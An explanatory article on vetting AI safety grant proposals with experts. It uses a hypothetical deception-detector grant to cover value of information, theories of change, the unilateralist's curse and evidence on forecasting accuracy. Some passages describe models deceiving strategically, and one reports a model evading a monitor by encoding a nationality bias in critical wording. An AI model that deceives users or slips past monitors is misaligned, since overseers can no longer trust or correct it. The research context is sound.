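# Consulting experts on proposed AI safety interventions before funding them

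## What it means to validate a proposal with experts

Validating a proposal with experts means asking knowledgeable people to assess the case for it before committing money or people to it. In AI safety, the proposals are for research projects, technical safeguards, policies or new organisations intended to reduce the risk of serious harm from artificial intelligence. These proposals are mainly checked by funders, and also by teams deciding what to work on next. Experts can point out a missing step or a similar attempt that failed, but they can't prove that the intervention will work, because nobody has carried it out yet.

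### A hypothetical proposal

Suppose four researchers ask a foundation for two million dollars to fund two years of work on a new method of detecting deception in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The method reads a model's internal activity while it answers and raises an alarm when the model is trying to mislead the user. In a pilot, it told deceptive answers from honest ones 95% of the time.

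The sum is realistic. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, invited proposals for detecting and mitigating deceptive behaviour in models, with budgets of $300,000 to $1 million over one to three years. The upper tier of a broader call from the organisation offers $1 million to more than $5 million.

The foundation can't tell what the 95% measures. To score a detector, somebody has to label each test transcript as deceptive or honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argued that the field lacked examples anyone could label with confidence. They were concerned with strategic deception, in which a model says something false because of what the falsehood will make someone believe. Much that looks like strategic deception may have a simpler explanation. A model trained to answer wrongly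 whenever the user's name is Alice is probably just responding to the name by reflex. A model prompted to be a liar may just be playing the part. And a prompt can sometimes change what the model believes, in which case an answer that contradicts its earlier ones isn't a lie. If the pilot relied on role-play, the 95% could measure how well the detector identifies role-play, and the foundation might not be able to tell from the application.

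A detector that works in a pilot may also fail elsewhere. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), describing an earlier collection of test cases, notes that detectors often fail when researchers move them from one type of lie to another, particularly when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie. It also cites work in which simple detectors failed when the test statements changed from affirmative to negated.

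The foundation also doesn't know whether these four people can do the work, whether another lab quietly gave up on the same idea last year, or whether any AI developer would run the finished detector. Two years on, it may still not know whether the detector would catch a capable model that was trying to hide its intentions, which is what it cares about most.

### Why ask experts at all

The usual way to reduce this kind of uncertainty is to check past records, as an actuary checks a model of flood risk against flood records. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that catastrophic AI risk has no such records because the catastrophes haven't happened, and that waiting for them would defeat the purpose. The paper is about risk models, but the same difficulty applies to interventions, because a world in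 which the detector prevented a disaster looks much like a world in which no disaster was coming.

Trials help with part of this. The foundation could learn something by paying for three months of tests on a harder set of lies, but it can't run the next decade twice, once with the detector and once without. Environmental health has the same problem, and *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* concludes that formally questioning experts is one of the only options when a policy can't wait for conclusive evidence. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, slides based largely on work in climate and energy, Granger Morgan warns that asking experts is not a cheap alternative to doing the science. If the three months of tests would settle the matter, the foundation should pay for them.

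The other reason is that funders seldom know every field they fund. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications in the first round of its Alignment Project and funded 60. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the funded projects span mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Few programme officers could referee proposals in all of these fields. Mendel (2025) of Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, admitted in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* that its technical safety team sometimes lacked the expertise to tell good proposals from bad. The team had three grant investigators and was on course to give away over $140 million that year. By May 2026, Coefficient Giving expected to make around $1 billion in AI grants over the year, and *AI safety is extremely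 bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) described the number of people across the field able to vet opportunities as "tiny".

Both posts are recruitment notices, so their authors had reason to stress the shortage. A commenter on the second post found the shortage puzzling because another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, hires temporary grantmakers, including the commenter, who investigate for a month or two and then allocate millions of dollars using common sense. The commenter argued that if this works, vetting is easy, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop. The post's author replied that much of the scarce staff time goes into designing new projects and finding founders for them, and wondered whether grantmakers with more time and context would have made all the same choices. Neither cited results from the grants.

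### What an expert can answer

"Is this a good proposal?" is a poor question to ask an expert because it combines at least six others, and a person who can answer one of them often can't answer another.

1. Is the problem real? The detection proposal assumes that models will deceive strategically and that ordinary methods won't deal with it. Flattery, by contrast, shows up in behaviour, so Smith and colleagues think developers can probably measure it and train it down. An expert on model behaviour can say which of the two the applicants are really chasing.

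2. Would the method work? It has to work on lies unlike those in the pilot, and it has to beat cheaper methods, such as asking the model follow-up questions. Schmidt Sciences wants tools that outperform any rival without access to the model's internals. Someone who has built detectors is the person to ask.

3. Can this team do it? Former colleagues and supervisors probably know more about this than the leading theorist does. They are also the least neutral people on the list.

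4. Has anyone tried it? A literature search finds what people published. A definition of expert consultation that *We're only in it for the knowledge?* quotes covers "published and unpublished knowledge", and the unpublished part, including the project somebody abandoned without writing it up, is the reason to phone a person.

5. Could it do harm? McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 AI safety experts and asked which activity would reduce risk most, what its theory of change was (the chain of steps by which it is supposed to reduce risk), and whether it could backfire. A detector could. Developers might trust its silence too much, or train a model against it and end up with a model that slips past. Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers trained a model to assess loan applications on data biased by nationality, with a monitor that penalised any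 explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language, and so got past the monitor.

6. Is it better than the alternatives? Two million dollars would also pay for other safety work. Staff at Coefficient Giving write up possible projects by importance, neglectedness and tractability, and MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a page on training placements there, lists interviews with outside experts as part of the job.

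Experts should answer only part of the sixth question. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (2022), a chapter on conservation decisions, advises asking experts only to estimate facts, not to say what to do. An expert can estimate how likely each of two projects is to succeed, but the foundation should decide how strongly it prefers a small chance of a large gain to a likely but modest one.

Funders' own lists cover these questions unevenly. AISI's *How to apply* sets five criteria for the Alignment Project, and Schmidt Sciences has six. DARPA, the American defence research agency, uses the eight questions in its *Heilmeier Catechism* to think through every proposed research programme.

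| Question | Schmidt Sciences | AISI | DARPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem real? | Fit with agenda; potential impact | Relevant | Who cares, and what difference would success make? |
| Would the method work? | Scientific quality and rigour | Feasible | What is new, and why will it succeed? |
| Can this team do it? | Team expertise; feasibility and scope | Team and resources | Only cost and duration |
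| Has anyone tried it? | No separate criterion | Innovative | How do people do it today? |
| Could it do harm? | No separate criterion | No separate criterion | What are the risks? |
| Is it better than the alternatives? | Only whether the budget suits the project | Only whether the budget suits the project | No separate question |

The last two rows have little in them. AISI does ask applicants to consider risks, but it asks under feasibility, so it probably means risks to the project. It seems odd that funders of safety work don't ask outright whether a successful project could backfire, though reviewers may raise this unprompted. Unlike the six questions, DARPA's list also includes the mid-term and final "exams" that will check for success. To name those exams in advance, applicants have to say what failure would look like.

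### Peer review, evaluation and endorsement

Validating a proposal happens when there is only a plan, whereas engineers use "validation" and "verification" for checks on a system that somebody is building. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities for AI safety, defines validation in its glossary as ensuring that a system meets the needs of its users, its developer or society. It defines verification as justifying the claim that the system meets its specification.

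That is also what separates it from the peer review of finished work. A journal referee has results to look at and asks whether they support the conclusions. The expert who reads the detection proposal has a plan and a pilot, and has to predict. (Funders often call their own panels peer review as well. Those panels are validating proposals, whatever the name.)

Evaluation comes after the work is done. AISI does both for the same grants. A panel assesses the full application beforehand, and on completion the grantees submit a final evaluation report, which staff check against the agreed outcomes. Even a very positive final report can leave open the funder's main question, which is whether anyone will use the work. For example, the four researchers could deliver their detector on time and meet every milestone without any developer ever using it.

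Endorsement is the easiest of the three to seek by accident. If a foundation officer who already likes a proposal calls two well-known people who also like it, and a "no" from either wouldn't have changed anything, the officer was collecting support. Some funders guard against this. At the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), technical reviewers without conflicts of interest work independently of the programme director, who recommends what to fund and has to justify the choice. AISI assigns each shortlisted applicant a sponsor who helps improve the proposal, and keeps sponsors off the panel that judges it. William Sutherland and Mark Burgman go further in the University of Cambridge's *Experts Only*, arguing that experts should provide and assess evidence but not advise decision-makers directly, because doing so can compromise their impartiality.

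Applicants can also present experts' support for a research area as support for their own proposal. For example, the *Singapore Consensus* has a section on monitoring AI systems, and more than 100 people attended the conference behind it. Their agreement that monitoring deserves research is not evidence that an applicant's monitoring method will work.

### The basic terms

Suppose the foundation writes to three domain experts, people with deep knowledge of the subject the proposal depends on. Here these are researchers who have built lie detectors for language models. The foundation might also consult a superforecaster, a generalist with a measured record of accurate probability forecasts, such as an accountant who has done well in forecasting tournaments for years but has never trained a model.

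Each expert gives a probability judgement, a number for how likely they think something is. For example, an expert might give a 30% probability that within two years the method will catch four-fifths of lies of a type new to it, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of honest answers. Words like "likely" are too vague for this. Morgan describes an exercise in which members of a committee advising the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on such words, and the lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by four orders of magnitude.

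Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated expert gives each of a hundred projects a 30% chance of success, about thirty should succeed. People, including experts, tend to be overconfident. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* reports that when people are asked for a range they are 90% sure contains the right answer, their range typically contains it half the time or less.

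Elicitation is a structured procedure for getting experts' judgements, usually as numbers with reasons. In Morgan's interviews, for example, experts give their best guess last, because people who start from one number tend not to move far enough from it. A Delphi study is an elicitation in rounds. Experts answer separately, see anonymous summaries of the others' answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers.

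Aggregation combines several answers into one, such as averaging 10%, 30% and 50% to get 30%. This can mislead, because if two experts say 5% and two say 75%, the average is 40%, which none of them believes. Morgan generally prefers to show the spread of answers, since experts may understand the science quite differently. The foundation would do better to find the crux, the question whose answer would change someone's mind about the proposal. Here the crux might be whether anyone can collect trustworthy examples of deception.

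An LLM panel is several instances of a large language model that answer in place of human experts, often in different expert roles. The foundation could have one copy of Claude read the application as a specialist in model internals and another as a security engineer. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe were keen to find out whether this works, and some were uneasy about how little it had been validated.

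Red-teaming a proposal means assigning people or models to find ways the plan would fail or do harm. For example, two staff members might spend a day arguing that the detector will give developers false confidence. The Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2026) uses the term this way, to mean independent challenge to an organisation's plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions. In AI, however, the term often means attacking a model to make it misbehave.

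### What the evidence has to show

Whether validating proposals with experts is worth the effort depends on whether experts judge proposals accurately and whether funders make better decisions when they consult them.

Morgan cautions that people can know a great deal about a topic and still have little basis for predicting it, and that we should doubt their predictions more as the question moves from natural science towards how people will behave. So an expert's view on whether the proposed detection method will work on a new type of lie probably deserves more weight than the same expert's view on whether AI companies will adopt it.

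Accuracy doesn't guarantee a better decision. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* recounts that Froggatt clearly predicted the cane toad's invasiveness in 1936, but political and public pressure led to a widespread release. The toad's spread is nevertheless remembered as a failure of experts. An expert can also improve the foundation's decision despite giving a useless estimate. For example, an expert whose 30% estimate is badly off might mention that every transcript in the pilot is role-play, and the applicants might then redesign the test.

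The two questions need different evidence. For the first, someone has to record experts' predictions and compare them with what happened. For the second, someone has to compare the funder's decision with what it would have been without the experts, which is only possible if the funder writes down a provisional decision before they reply. Even in health care, where people have more practice at consulting experts, *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found a lack of empirical evidence behind the recommendations on almost every choice of method.

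## Deciding whether to consult and what to ask

Making a provisional decision is also the quickest way to find out whether consulting is worthwhile. If the foundation would reject the detection project whatever the experts said, it shouldn't pay for their verdict, however accurate. IDinsight's *Valuing New Information* (2022), slides from a research organisation that advises on development programmes, starts with the decision and the options. It then covers what the client already believes and how likely the current choice is to be wrong, and only after that whether new information would improve the choice by more than it costs.

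The exercise can be useful even before anyone consults an expert. IDinsight's *Improving decisions about evidence* suggests that clients who state how effective they think a programme is may find that their current decision doesn't fit their beliefs.

### What a panel's advice is worth

Suppose the foundation thinks the detector would be worth $5 million if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails, and gives it a 30% chance. The grant costs $2 million, so success means a net gain of $3 million and failure a loss of $2 million. In millions of dollars, the expected value is:

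0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.5

The foundation therefore declines. It would need a chance of success above 40% to fund the project.

Now suppose it can consult a panel that approves 80% of projects that would succeed and 30% of those that would fail. If the foundation does whatever the panel advises, the expected value is:

0.8 × 0.3 × 3 − 0.3 × 0.7 × 2 = 0.72 − 0.42 = 0.30

The panel's approval would raise the chance of success from 30% to 53%, above the 40% needed to justify funding. Without advice, the foundation would decline and gain nothing, so the $300,000 it expects to gain with advice is the most it should spend on getting it.

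A panel that approves 55% of the good projects and 50% of the bad ones is slightly better than a coin toss. Its approval raises the chance of success only to 32%, so following its advice would lose the foundation about $205,000 on average. The foundation would decline whether or not the panel approved, so the advice has no value.

The value also depends on how undecided the foundation is to begin with, so outside review is best kept for close calls. The better panel would be worth $600,000 to a foundation that started at 40%. It would be worth nothing to one that started below 20%, which wouldn't fund the project even if the panel approved it, or to one that started above 70%, which would fund it even if the panel rejected it.

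The least certain input is the panel's accuracy. A foundation that has never compared past reviews with outcomes is guessing at the 80% and the 30%. It can still calculate how accurate the panel needs to be. Here, the panel must approve good projects more than about 1.6 times as often as bad ones. The calculation leaves out the value of advice that improves the project.

### What consulting costs

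Experts' fees are usually a smaller concern than the time taken from their other work. Five experts working two days each at $2,000 a day would cost $20,000, well under the $300,000 limit. But the people best able to judge a deception detector are often those who would otherwise be building one. If a funder asked three experts to spend a day on each of 800 applications, roughly the number AISI received in its first round, the reviews would take 2,400 working days, or about ten years of one person's work.

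Delay can cost more than the experts' fees. *Predicting Progress* (Wu, 2024) describes a trial in which the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, gave reviewers six weeks to assess proposals of a few pages. If waiting for the panel cut the detector's value from $5 million to $4.5 million, the value of the advice would fall from $300,000 to $180,000. The advice would be worth nothing if the detector's value fell to $3.75 million.

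Experts' answers also become outdated. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most expected that language models wouldn't match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so within months of the survey.

Some proposals are dangerous to circulate. A plan to study how models could evade companies' current monitors might help someone evade them, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, point out that disclosure may itself be what people disagree about. The foundation can describe the intended result to reviewers and withhold the method, but their estimates will be worse. Some of Wu's reviewers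 felt they were guessing, mainly because the proposals lacked detail about methods.

### When a pilot is better

A pilot is a better choice than a panel when the team can test the doubtful step soon, for much less than the full grant, and under conditions close to the real ones. Suppose three months of tests on unfamiliar lies would cost $150,000, and 90% of projects that would succeed pass them, as do 10% of those that would fail. By the same formula, the tests are worth $670,000, or $520,000 after their cost, compared with $280,000 for the panel after fees. If the panel and the tests make mistakes independently, asking the panel first and testing only the projects it approves is also worth about $520,000. The foundation would pay for fewer tests, but the panel would reject a fifth of the good projects before they could be tested.

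Those pass rates are optimistic. If the new tests were as easy to pass by accident as role-play, most of the bad projects would pass too, and the advantage would disappear.

The charity evaluator GiveWell (2026) reports making 18 grants in 2025, about $39 million in all, specifically to inform later funding decisions. How much a funder should spend on learning depends on how often it will use the answer. GiveWell's *How Do You Value Information?* gives the example of tasting the coffee at all five shops near an office, which makes sense for someone who will buy a cup every day for a year but not for someone in town for a weekend. A foundation that expects to fund ten more detectors can justify a more expensive pilot than it could for this one grant alone.

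Measurement can also show that experts are wrong. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial of whether access to language models helps novices with laboratory work. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the models helped less than most of the experts and forecasters had expected. But a three-month pilot can't show whether AI companies will adopt the detector in two years' time, or whether a much more capable model will learn to evade it, so the foundation still has to ask experts about those steps.

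### From a theory of change to questions

Before writing any questions, the foundation should write out the project's theory of change. For the detector it might be:

1. Lying leaves a recognisable trace in a model's internal activity.
2. The researchers can collect enough trustworthy examples of lies.
3. The detector catches kinds of lie absent from those examples.
4. It still works on the models that companies release in 2029.
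5. At least one major developer runs it.
6. Somebody acts on its alarms, and wouldn't have discovered the lies some other way.

If an expert gives each of six steps an 80% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has a 26% chance. The foundation should then decline, even though no single step looks weak.

How finely to divide the chain is a matter of judgement. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) break cyberattacks into steps to estimate their risk, and generally split a step until an expert can estimate it. They leave out steps that the outcome doesn't strictly require, and steps that would fail for a reason they have already counted. If the steps are too narrow, experts may each imagine a different route to the outcome, and the combined figure may not describe any coherent scenario. To check their method,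 Murray and colleagues gave one expert reviewer twelve probabilities, three of them deliberately wrong and with false reasons attached. The reviewer objected to all three. One reviewer isn't much evidence, but a foundation could easily run the same check.

The foundation needs outside estimates only for those of the six steps where an answer could decide whether the project clears the 40% line. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, developed a way to find such cruxes in interviews of about an hour. They spoke to three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk, and first asked each for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Then they asked for an event that was at least 10% likely by some nearer date and would change this estimate a lot, and for the new estimate if it happened. They later thought they should also have asked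 how likely the event was. The 10% minimum matters because interviewees tended to drift towards dramatic, improbable events.

A foundation could ask a detection expert, "What might you learn in the next six months that would most change your mind about this project?" Its staff should then turn the answer into precisely worded questions, as McCaslin and colleagues did when they wrote 75 questions based on interviews. Eight superforecasters made estimates on some of these and on popular questions from forecasting platforms. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative.

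"Informative" here means how much the answer is expected to change someone's belief, which differs from how useful the answer is to a funder. News that moved an expert from 5% to 20% would be very informative in this sense, but the foundation would decline to fund the proposal at either figure.

People who disagree about AI often have different cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their minds. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the group concerned about AI mostly chose questions about alignment, which is whether AI systems reliably do what people intend. The sceptics' cruxes were more often about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful AI. A foundation that interviews only enthusiasts for detectors will probably not learn what would persuade a sceptic.

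Once the foundation has picked a step, it needs a question that events can settle. On new kinds of lie, a bad question would be:

> Is this a promising way to detect deception?

An expert might say yes because the idea is interesting or because the field is short of people, and nothing that happened later could prove the answer wrong. A better version would be:

> Suppose the foundation makes the grant by March 2027. How likely is it that by March 2029 the detector will catch at least 80% of lies of a kind not found in its training data, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of honest answers, in a test that an outside lab designs? If the foundation doesn't make the grant, how likely is it that someone will have such a detector by then?

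The date and the thresholds let the foundation check the answer later. The comparison matters even more. If the expert answers 35% with the grant and 25% without it, the grant raises the chance of success by ten percentage points. If success is worth $5 million, the expected benefit of the $2 million grant is $500,000, not the $1.75 million the foundation would calculate from the 35% alone.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about safeguards in a similar way. Experts estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3% as things stood, and 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.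 The drop from 1.25% to 0.4% is the experts' estimate of the two safeguards' combined effect.

Even a question with a date can have loopholes. In the trial that Wu describes, reviewers estimated how likely a life-science team funded by 2025 was to reach each of two milestones before 2031, and how much reaching it would matter. One milestone was to screen tens of thousands of genes for interactions with phages, viruses that infect bacteria, and publish the promising ones. A reviewer complained that vague milestones reward teams for doing something "good enough", and suggested splitting this one into building the gene library, checking that the genes work, screening them against 20 phages, publishing, and sharing the library. A loophole makes success more likely and less valuable, so it distorts both estimates. Applicants who write their own milestones have a reason to leave loopholes in. But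 milestones shouldn't specify the method too tightly, since researchers may need to change techniques.

It also helps to ask about feasibility and importance separately. One of Wu's reviewers said that people who doubt a project will work tend to rate its impact lower too. A funder who then multiplies the two figures counts the same doubt twice. Wu's trial shows that reviewers can answer such questions, but without a control group it can't show that the answers lead to better grants.

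### When any funder can go ahead alone

So far the foundation has risked only its own money and time. Suppose the four researchers also want to publish a way of training models to lie without setting off detectors, so that other labs can test their defences. Five foundations consider funding the work. Four decline because they think publishing the method would help attackers more than defenders. The fifth funds it, and the method becomes public despite the four refusals.

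When several actors share a goal and any of them can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, so the group acts too often even if nobody in it is selfish or biased. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 a grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two because he thought they could do little harm, and the rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

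In the paper's model, each actor estimates the step's value with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If each actor has a probability *p* of wrongly approving a harmful step, the chance that at least one of *N* actors takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single actor wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is about 50% with four actors and 82% with ten. Applicants who take a rejected proposal from funder to funder produce the same effect.

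*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments in which participants, including elected policymakers, doctors and AI researchers, usually acted alone too often. They did so less when only a few of them could act and they knew the stakes were high, because they were reluctant to take sole responsibility for a bad outcome.

Before funding the publication, the foundation should ask other funders and labs whether they considered something similar and why they held back. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, which is about campaigning on behalf of AI systems that may deserve moral consideration, recommends much the same check. In its example, ten organisations each have a 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful campaign, so the chance that all ten hold back is about 35%. If internal and external criticism cut each organisation's error rate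 to 3%, that chance would rise to about 74%. The 3% is an assumed figure that nobody has measured.

Bostrom and colleagues add that a consultation is biased towards going ahead if it leaves out people who chose not to develop the ability to take the step because they thought it was a bad idea. A foundation that consults only researchers who already train deceptive models has this problem.

A funder that can't consult others can require a stronger case than usual. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse afflicts naive actors, not those who take it into account. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, where good and bad steps are equally common, a lone actor should go ahead if its estimate of the step's value is above zero. With two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1.

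Consultation can also make the foundation too cautious. If it holds back whenever anyone it consults objects, each person has a veto and the most pessimistic one decides. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If four people each hold a veto, they will block a project with a true value of +1 about half the time. A majority vote avoids both problems because it follows the middle opinion, so one outlier can neither start the project nor stop it. The foundation can also treat objections as advice and overrule them when it can explain why they're wrong.

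*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to deferring in general. It cites people such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, who did great good by acting alone, and argues that conformity and the punishment of dissenters already hold people back too much. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour their principle. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right level of independence. Neither side counts cases, so the historical examples are weak evidence either way.

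The objection to me-too caution seems right for most grants. If the detector fails, the foundation has lost $2 million and hardly anyone else is worse off, so it can back an idea that every other funder dislikes. But nobody can unpublish a method of defeating detectors, so the foundation should want most of the informed people it asks to agree before it funds work on one. Their agreement helps only if they share the foundation's aims. As a commenter on the post notes, the argument assumes that everyone is acting for the common good, and a company that takes a risk for profit has a different problem from misplaced optimism.

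## Finding and choosing the experts

Which experts the foundation needs depends on which steps of the proposal are in doubt, so it should list the kinds of knowledge it needs before it lists any names. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on expert knowledge elicitation in food and feed safety risk assessment* (2020) also puts defining the problem before selecting the experts. A foundation that starts with names will probably choose people its staff already know.

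Evaluating the detector's theory of change requires knowledge of model internals, test design, the pace of AI progress, and how AI companies choose monitors and respond to their alarms. A specialist in model internals may never have worked anywhere that runs monitors.

### Where to look

The literature is the easiest place to start. An afternoon's search will find most of the people who have published a lie detector for language models, but it will miss engineers whose employers don't let them publish and people who moved on after their detectors failed.

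The usual next step is to ask those authors whom else to call. Referrals reach people who don't publish, but they tend to stay inside one school of thought. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein came from rival traditions, one sceptical of experts' intuition and the other admiring. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they noted that each had a separate circle of colleagues who mostly shared his attitudes and reinforced the differences between the two men.

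Suppose half of the qualified people think that reading a model's internals is a promising way to catch lies, and each person recommends someone who shares their view 90% of the time (an invented figure). If the foundation starts with an enthusiast and follows a chain of four recommendations, there is a 66% chance that all four people recommended will be enthusiasts. If people recommended others regardless of their views, the chance would be 6%. The foundation could easily mistake the four enthusiasts' agreement for confirmation.

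A funder can start separate referral chains from people who have disagreed with each other in print, and ask everyone it calls, "Who knows this subject well and would tell us not to fund this?"

Recruiting from one audience causes the same problem on a larger scale. The research group Epoch AI analysed a survey of 421 people who forecast AI progress during 2025, most of them recruited through one organisation's newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Most of those with experience in AI had five years or less.

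The biorisk survey mentioned earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, had 46 expert participants. They included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of an engineering biology consortium, people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think-tank researchers. Of the 46, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity only and 17% in laboratory biology only.

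People who tried something similar are harder to find. Other funders may remember a grant that ended early, and old workshop programmes list talks that never became publications. The people who did the work can say what went wrong, though they may blame the idea when they actually lacked time or skill. Someone who gave up in 2024 was also working with much weaker models.

The affected practitioners are the engineers who would run the detector and the staff who would answer its alarms. They might know that their company would never accept a monitor that slowed every reply by half a second, which no literature search would reveal. But they know today's systems better than those of 2029, and some will need their employer's permission to talk.

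Critics who have published are easy to find. Smith and colleagues, who doubted that anyone could yet evaluate a deception detector properly, would be obvious people to call. But a search for published critics misses people who thought the idea was hopeless and never wrote about it, so the foundation should also ask well-informed researchers why they chose to work on something else.

An open call reaches people the staff haven't heard of. The European Commission's (2016) rules for its expert groups require a call to state the selection criteria and the expertise needed, and to stay open for at least four weeks. But the people who answer are the ones with time to spare. An open call is probably too slow for a single $2 million grant, but a foundation that reviews detectors every year could use one to build a list of reviewers.

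### Screening the list

The foundation can then screen the candidates for relevance, record and interests. For relevance, it should ask what a candidate has done recently on the step in doubt. Having once led a large laboratory counts for little. For record, it can ask for checkable past predictions, though most researchers will have none, and a funder may have to start recording predictions itself. When choosing members of its scientific panels, EFSA also looks for people who have worked effectively with expert bodies before, and it wants a broad range of perspectives as well as scientific excellence.

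Field's survey shows that being an "AI expert" is weak evidence of relevant expertise. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate-level training or professional experience in machine learning. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. They rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning.

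A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had heard only the name. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which means keeping control of systems more capable than their supervisors. It was 63% for instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Only 21% knew that idea well or fairly well. The safety researchers, in turn, knew somewhat less about the harder machine-learning topics.

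People who knew the safety ideas were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the literature. Alternatively, people who find the worry unconvincing may not read about it. Respondents also read a short passage, usually about the dangers of advanced technology. It hardly changed their views, which counts somewhat against Field's explanation.

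About 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers, about ten in all, came from a single fellowship, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about the field as a whole. But a foundation can't assume that a machine learning professor has thought about models that deceive on purpose, or that a safety researcher would notice a statistical mistake in the pilot.

### Predicting a laboratory trial

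The clearest evidence close to AI safety on how well experts predict comes from the Active Site laboratory trial of novices, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to leading language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet only.

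The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless type of virus. Participants got no protocol and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

Before the results were in, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group would complete all three core tasks. These were the median forecasts:

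| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts were less accurate than the superforecasters but more accurate than the virologists. Of the 15 most accurate forecasters across 12 questions about the trial, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists.

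Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small and the differences noisy. None of the four comparisons they report between groups was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The closest was between the virologists and everyone else on the language-model group, with a p-value of 0.065. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the three groups came out in the same order more than 75% of the time, which is decent but far from conclusive evidence for the ranking.

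The virologists also forecast the effect of the models better than the success rates. Their medians imply that access to language models would raise the success rate by a factor of about 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. Only nine participants completed the core tasks, so the trial couldn't measure the effect precisely. Hong and colleagues' statistical model, which pools evidence from all the tasks, estimates the factor for the core sequence at 1.32, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. That range includes both groups' forecasts, and dividing one median by another is a crude way to infer a forecast. But funders usually care about how much difference something makes, and the virologists may not have been the worst group at predicting that.

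The virologists may have overestimated the novices because they are used to students who have a supervisor and a written protocol. Few virologists have watched someone work out alone which reagent to order.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The larger comparison comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025.

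Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate overall. Excluding the educated public, the most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Members of the educated public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. So screening participants for skill was worthwhile, but it made little difference whether that skill was forecasting or subject expertise.

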